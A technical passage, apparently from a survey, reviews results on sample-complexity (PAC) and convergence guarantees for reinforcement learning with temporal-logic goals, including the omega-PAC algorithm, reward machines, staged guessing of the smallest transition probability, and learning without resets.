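The example also separates the difficulty of choosing ζ from that of knowing when to stop. Some policy satisfies F h with probability 1, so by Lemma 1(4) every ζ is correct here, and the learner does not have to find a threshold. It still needs about 1.6/p samples. With a correct ζ, the learner is maximising the right quantity, but it cannot work out from ζ when to stop. The same holds for the two reward schemes that Hahn and colleagues introduced in 2020, since their expected totals equal R(π, ζ)/(1−ζ) and, without ordinary discounting, waiting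 in g does not reduce them.

### Goals that fade with time

The conjecture does hold for discounted rewards. In the 2023 paper, Yang and colleagues explain why by proving that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. An objective here is a function that assigns a number to every infinite run. It is uniformly continuous if for every ε there is a horizon H such that any two runs that agree for the first H steps have values within ε of each other.

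The proof cuts each run off after H steps. The learner gives each history of H steps the value of one arbitrary run that begins with it. If H is large enough, this value is wrong by at most ε/2. The learner then treats whole histories as states and applies ORLC, a PAC algorithm for rewards over a fixed number of steps that Dann and colleagues published in 2019.

A second theorem covers any objective f that a program can calculate to any desired accuracy by reading only a finite part of the run. Such an f is uniformly continuous, and the program can also find a suitable H. Every such objective is therefore PAC-learnable in a finite number of computing steps.

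An LTL formula fits into this scheme as a function that is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Because the function takes only these two values, it is uniformly continuous exactly when the formula is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine its value. For objectives in general, uniform continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. Yang and colleagues give an objective that is 0 for the single sequence abaabaaab…, with ever longer stretches of a, and 1 for everything else. No finite H is enough to determine its value for every run, yet it is trivially learnable because a finite environment produces that sequence with probability 0.

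They prove learnability for three objectives from earlier work. The first is the simple reward machine, an automaton that gives discounted rewards. The second is the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, which discounts by γ₁ at accepting states and by γ₂ elsewhere, with both factors below 1. The third is geometric LTL, in which each "eventually" or "always" expires with a fixed probability at every step.

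The guarantee can be very weak. With both of Bozkurt's factors at 0.99 and an allowed error of 0.05, the paper's bound gives a horizon of about 760 steps. The three-state environment above has roughly 10⁵⁹⁰ possible histories of that length. Yang and colleagues dropped the requirement of a polynomial bound for this paper, so any finite number is allowed. More specialised algorithms for discounted rewards do far better.

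Yang and colleagues add that the same strategy works for the method that Hahn and colleagues published in 2019, but they don't prove it. The F h example shows that the strategy fails for the sink reward as originally defined. A run that reaches h after a million steps has value 1 and a run that never reaches it has value 0, although the two are identical for a million steps. The horizon formula for Bozkurt's scheme also fails here because it requires γ₂ < 1, and the sink reward does not discount while the agent waits, which corresponds to γ₂ = 1. The claim becomes true if one adds an ordinary discount factor γ below 1, as Q-learning's convergence theorem requires, because events far in the future then carry little weight.

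The learner's guarantee then applies to the discounted reward, and a policy that meets it may still have little chance of satisfying the formula. If p = 0.000001 in M₁ and reaching h after t steps is worth γᵗ with γ = 0.999, the best policy has a discounted value of just under 0.001. A policy that always picks a₂ has value 0, which is well within a tolerance of 0.05, so a PAC learner may return it even though it never reaches h. To prevent this, the user can set a much smaller tolerance or move γ closer to 1. For the best policy's discounted value to reach 0.95, γ must be within about p/19 of 1, which here is 5 × 10⁻⁸, and choosing such a γ requires knowing roughly how small p is.

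## 2023–2026: Guarantees that need a further parameter or hold only in the limit

In 2023, Perez and colleagues replied to the impossibility proofs with an algorithm that has a finite sample bound for every omega-regular objective. They accept the proofs but argue that the numbers of states and actions do not fully capture how complex an environment is, so the bound should also depend on how quickly a run's long-term behaviour becomes apparent. They had a precedent in average rewards, which also have no PAC guarantee of the usual kind, but for which Kearns and Singh gave a bound in 2002 that depends on a mixing time, a measure of how fast a policy's average reward approaches its long-run value.

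### The recurrence time

Under a positional policy, every run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps visiting all of them. Perez and colleagues define the ε-recurrence time of the policy as the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1−ε, a run of length T visits every state of some such set twice. The ε-recurrence time of an MDP is the largest such value over all positional policies.

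A run of T steps is therefore usually long enough to show whether its infinite continuation succeeds. Perez and colleagues illustrate this with a method that estimates how likely a fixed policy is to satisfy the goal. The method samples C runs of length T and counts those that have settled in a set with an accepting state. If C ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), the share of such runs is within 2ε of the true probability, with probability at least 1−δ. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, 600 runs are enough.

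In the earlier example of staying in s₀, where action b slips with a small probability p, an agent that always picks b has a 0.95 probability of slipping within about 3/p steps. So for ε = 0.05, T is about 3,000 when p is 0.001 and about 3 million when p is one in a million. A learner given T can tell how long it must try b without a slip before treating b as safe.

### The ω-PAC algorithm

The algorithm, called ω-PAC, is model-based and builds on R-MAX, a reward-learning algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2003. It works on the product of the environment and the automaton, and its inputs include T. A state–action pair counts as known once the learner has sampled it k times. The learner repeats four steps:

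1. Build a model of the product. For known pairs, use the observed frequencies. For unknown pairs, assume that the action leads to certain success.
2. Compute an optimal positional policy for this model.
3. If this policy can reach only known pairs within T steps, stop and return it.
4. Otherwise, follow the policy in the real environment for T steps from the starting state, and update the counts.

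The optimistic assumption in step 1 makes the learner explore, because policies that lead to unknown pairs look good in the model. It also justifies stopping once the best policy in the model uses only known pairs, because that policy does at least as well as every unexplored alternative, even when those alternatives are valued optimistically.

Perez and colleagues choose k so that, with probability at least 1−δ, every estimated transition probability of a known pair is within ε/(|S|T) of the truth:

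k = ⌈ ln(2|S||A|/δ) · |S|²T² / (2ε²) ⌉.

Over T steps, errors of this size change the probability of settling in a successful set by at most ε. Runs that have not settled by then add at most 2ε, so the model misjudges each policy by at most 3ε. The learner may overrate the policy it returns by 3ε and underrate the best one by 3ε, which explains the 6ε in the first theorem:

- **Theorem 1 (correctness).** With probability at least 1−δ, the policy that ω-PAC returns is 6ε-optimal.
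- **Theorem 2 (sample complexity).** With probability at least 1−2δ, the learner's current policy fails to be 9ε-optimal for at most Õ(|S|³|A|T³/ε⁴) steps, where Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

In the s₀ example with ε = 0.05, the required accuracy ε/(|S|T) is about p/120, so the learner samples b often enough to distinguish p from 0.

### The bound in a small gridworld

For the task of visiting cells s and g for ever, the product has |S| = 12, |A| = 4 and T = 19. Perez and colleagues set ε = 1/20 and δ = 1/10, and the formula gives

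k = ln(960) · 228² · 200 ≈ 71 million

samples for each of the 48 pairs, or up to 3.4 billion in all. In return, Theorem 1 promises only a policy within 0.3 of the optimum. To promise 0.05, the user has to set ε to 1/120, which multiplies k by at least 36. The exact bound behind Theorem 2 comes to about 13 trillion steps, for a tolerance of 0.45.

The algorithm took about 40 minutes on a laptop processor. Perez and colleagues never saw it return a suboptimal policy, and they suggest that k may be larger than necessary in practice. They also tested different values of k on a chain of eight states, running the algorithm 20 times for each, and found that a small k was usually enough.

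### Supplying T

The user has to supply T, which determines both the length of the runs and the value of k. Overestimating T is safe but requires more sampling, while underestimating it removes the guarantee. Suppose p is one in a million in the s₀ example and the user sets T = 10. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the learner treats b as known after about 350,000 samples, and the chance that none of them contains a slip is about 70 per cent. In that case, it may return the policy that always picks b, which is certain to fail.

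A user who knows p_min, the smallest non-zero transition probability, can calculate an upper limit for T:

T ≤ 2|S| · ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^|S|).

The proof considers a worst case in which the run must make |S| unlikely transitions in a row, so the limit can grow exponentially with |S|. In the gridworld, p_min is 0.2 and the formula gives about 22 billion for T, but the true value is 19. If T were set to 22 billion, ω-PAC would need about 10²⁶ samples per pair.

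T itself can also be exponential in |S|. In an example that is not from the paper, the agent tosses a fair coin at every step. It reaches the goal after 20 heads in a row, but any tail sends it back to the start. This environment has only 21 states, and every transition has a probability of at least 0.5, yet reaching the goal takes about 2 million steps on average.

### An answer to the theorem or a restriction?

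ω-PAC is not a PAC algorithm by Yang and colleagues' definition, because its bound depends on the transition probabilities through T. It becomes one if the environments are restricted to those with T below a fixed limit. This restriction excludes the lower bound's pair M₁ and M₂ once p is small enough, since their T is about 3/p. Without this limit, ω-PAC applies to every finite environment, because each has a finite T. The dependence on T matters to a user because the agent knows |S| and |A| beforehand but can't determine T from a fixed number of samples.

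The bound is also far above the proven minimum. For M₁ with p = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, the lower bound is 1,609 samples. With ε = 0.05, ω-PAC requires nearly 80 billion samples per pair, mainly because k grows with T².

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) and Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) had already proved PAC results for reachability, using algorithms that are given p_min. A learner that has p_min can count tries, as in the M₁ example, until it is confident that a set of states has no exit.

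Fu and Topcu (2014) assumed that the learner knows the graph of possible transitions. This is enough in the s₀ example, because the graph shows whether b can slip, but not in general. Suppose that in M₁ an exit by a₁ leads to h with probability 0.9 and to the dead end otherwise, that a₂ has the reverse probabilities, and that M₂ swaps the two actions. M₁ and M₂ then have the same graph, so the learner again has to wait for exits to tell them apart. Le, Wagner and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) that Fu and Topcu's method also requires a mixing time.

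Another option is to change the goal. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi had explored this with Alur, Bastani and Jothimurugan in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023). In discounted LTL, later events count for less, as they do with discounted rewards, so a formula no longer means what it does in standard LTL. Perez and colleagues mention this difference in the ω-PAC paper and keep the original logic.

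### Convergence without a known parameter

A learner that knows neither T nor p_min can still converge in the limit. Alur and colleagues had left open whether this is possible for all LTL goals, and Le and colleagues showed that it is, by translating the goal into a long-run average reward.

They use a reward machine, an automaton whose memory helps determine the reward, because rewards for individual transitions cannot express every goal. Their counterexample is a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. One trip does not affect the long-run average reward, so a car that makes the trip and then waits at home forever earns the same average as a car that never leaves. A reward machine can count the visits and reward waiting only after the first.

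For a general goal, the reward machine records every transition of the product that occurs in the run. From this record it computes which accepting end components appear to exist, and it assigns each of their states one action so that an agent following these actions keeps visiting accepting states. The agent earns 1 for each step on which it takes the assigned action. The machine assigns actions because an agent free to choose could earn the same reward by circling in a part of the component that contains no accepting state.

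The record may be incomplete, so an apparent end component may have an exit that the agent has not yet taken. An agent that stays there and repeats the same actions will eventually take the exit with probability 1, and the reward machine then updates the components. Rewards given by mistake before the update do not affect the long-run average. The machine can be very large because it needs separate internal states for different records. The gridworld product has 12 × 4 × 12 = 576 conceivable transitions, so there are up to 2⁵⁷⁶ possible records.

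Le and colleagues also needed an algorithm for average rewards that converges in every finite MDP. In stage k, their algorithm runs a PAC algorithm for discounted rewards with discount factor 1 − 1/k, tolerance 1/k and failure probability 1/k². The discounted total is roughly k times the average reward, so if two policies have different average rewards, their discounted totals eventually differ by more than the tolerance. Every successful stage after some point therefore returns an optimal policy. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

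### Guessing p_min

Palasamudram and colleagues (2026) study goals of reaching a target, using p_min and no rewards. In stage k, their learner assumes that p_min is at least 1/2ᵏ and sets both the tolerance and the failure probability to 1/2ᵏ. It samples runs, identifies end components by the counting argument above, and computes lower and upper bounds on the best achievable probability. It then returns the policy that looks best and moves to the next stage.

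The guess is correct once 1/2ᵏ ≤ p_min. When the tolerance is also smaller than the gap between the best positional policy and the next best, a successful stage returns an exactly optimal policy. If both conditions hold from stage K on, the expected number of later failures is at most

2⁻ᴷ + 2⁻ᴷ⁻¹ + 2⁻ᴷ⁻² + … = 2¹⁻ᴷ.

A number of failures with a finite expectation is itself finite with probability 1, which is the Borel–Cantelli lemma applied to this case.

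In M₁ with p = 0.001, both conditions hold from stage 10 on, and the chance of a failure at stage 10 or any later stage is at most 0.2 per cent. With p at one in a million, the learner has to reach stage 20. The learner is not given the value of p. A user who stops after stage k, however large k is, has a guarantee only for environments with p_min ≥ 1/2ᵏ. Palasamudram and colleagues also give a general lower bound on the gap between policies, but it is very pessimistic. For M₁ with p = 0.001, the bound is about 10⁻⁴¹, although the actual gap is 1. Using this bound would postpone the guarantee of exact optimality to stage 138.

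The 2024 paper by Le and colleagues proves that the values converge and that all policies are exactly optimal from some stage on. Palasamudram and colleagues credit it with only the first result and present their own guarantee as stronger. Their newer method does tie the stage at which policies become optimal to properties of the environment, and it comes with an implementation.

Extending it to all LTL goals with a translation that uses the sink of Hahn and colleagues would bring back the unknown ζ. The learner can avoid this by identifying the accepting end components again in each stage, using its current guess for p_min.

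The experiments cover nine standard benchmarks with 7 to 27,766 states. The policies settled at a median of stage 2, and at stage 7 in the slowest case. The samples needed ranged from 55 to 569 million. In one benchmark the optimal probability is 0, so every policy is optimal and the result is not evidence of learning. The theory requires too many runs to carry out, so Palasamudram and colleagues used far fewer. The results show that the approach can work, but they do not test the theoretical guarantee.

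On the Dining Philosophers benchmark, the policy was optimal from stage 2, but the upper and lower bounds began to converge only around stage 16. Until then, the bounds did not show that the policy was optimal. Even when the bounds meet, they are reliable only if the guess for p_min is low enough.

### Regret, and learning without resets

*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2025) studies regret, the total by which the policies used during learning fall short of the optimum. An algorithm is regret-free if the average shortfall per episode goes to zero. According to Kazemi and colleagues, the paper's method identifies the structure of the MDP from data with a certain confidence. The s₀ example shows that such confidence requires a lower bound on p_min.

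Palasamudram and colleagues consider this guarantee much weaker than convergence, because it allows infinitely many suboptimal policies. An algorithm that uses a bad policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on is regret-free but never stops making mistakes. However, unlike convergence in the limit, a regret bound caps the total loss after a given number of episodes.

All the methods so far let the agent return to the starting state. Kazemi, Perez, Somenzi and their co-authors (2026) study an agent that learns in a single endless run. They assume that the environment is communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the goal is an absolute liveness property, meaning that adding any finite sequence of steps to the start of a successful run leaves it successful. FG up and GF s qualify, but G up does not.

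These assumptions make mistakes reversible. Suppose the agent in the s₀ example can return after a slip, and the goal is FG s₀, to stay in s₀ from some moment on. If one of the two actions is safe, an agent that switches actions after each slip succeeds with probability 1, whatever p is.

In Kazemi and colleagues' method, the agent earns 1 for each accepting transition. It can also return the automaton, but not the environment, to its initial state for a penalty. If the penalty is too small, the agent may earn more by taking accepting transitions for a while, failing and resetting than by following a successful policy that rarely takes them. Kazemi and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty prevents this, but the threshold depends on the unknown environment, as the threshold for ζ does. Their convergence theorem therefore holds "for a suitable value of c", where c is the negative reward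 for a reset.

They compared the method with those of Hahn and colleagues and Bozkurt and colleagues, drawing 200 random settings per method and task and training for 10 million steps without resets. In many tasks the older methods failed under every setting, while the new method had some settings that led to an optimal policy in every task. Kazemi and colleagues also tuned the settings by hand and checked the policies with a model checker. A cost of 1 was enough in eight of the ten tasks, but one task needed a cost of 2 and another used 150.
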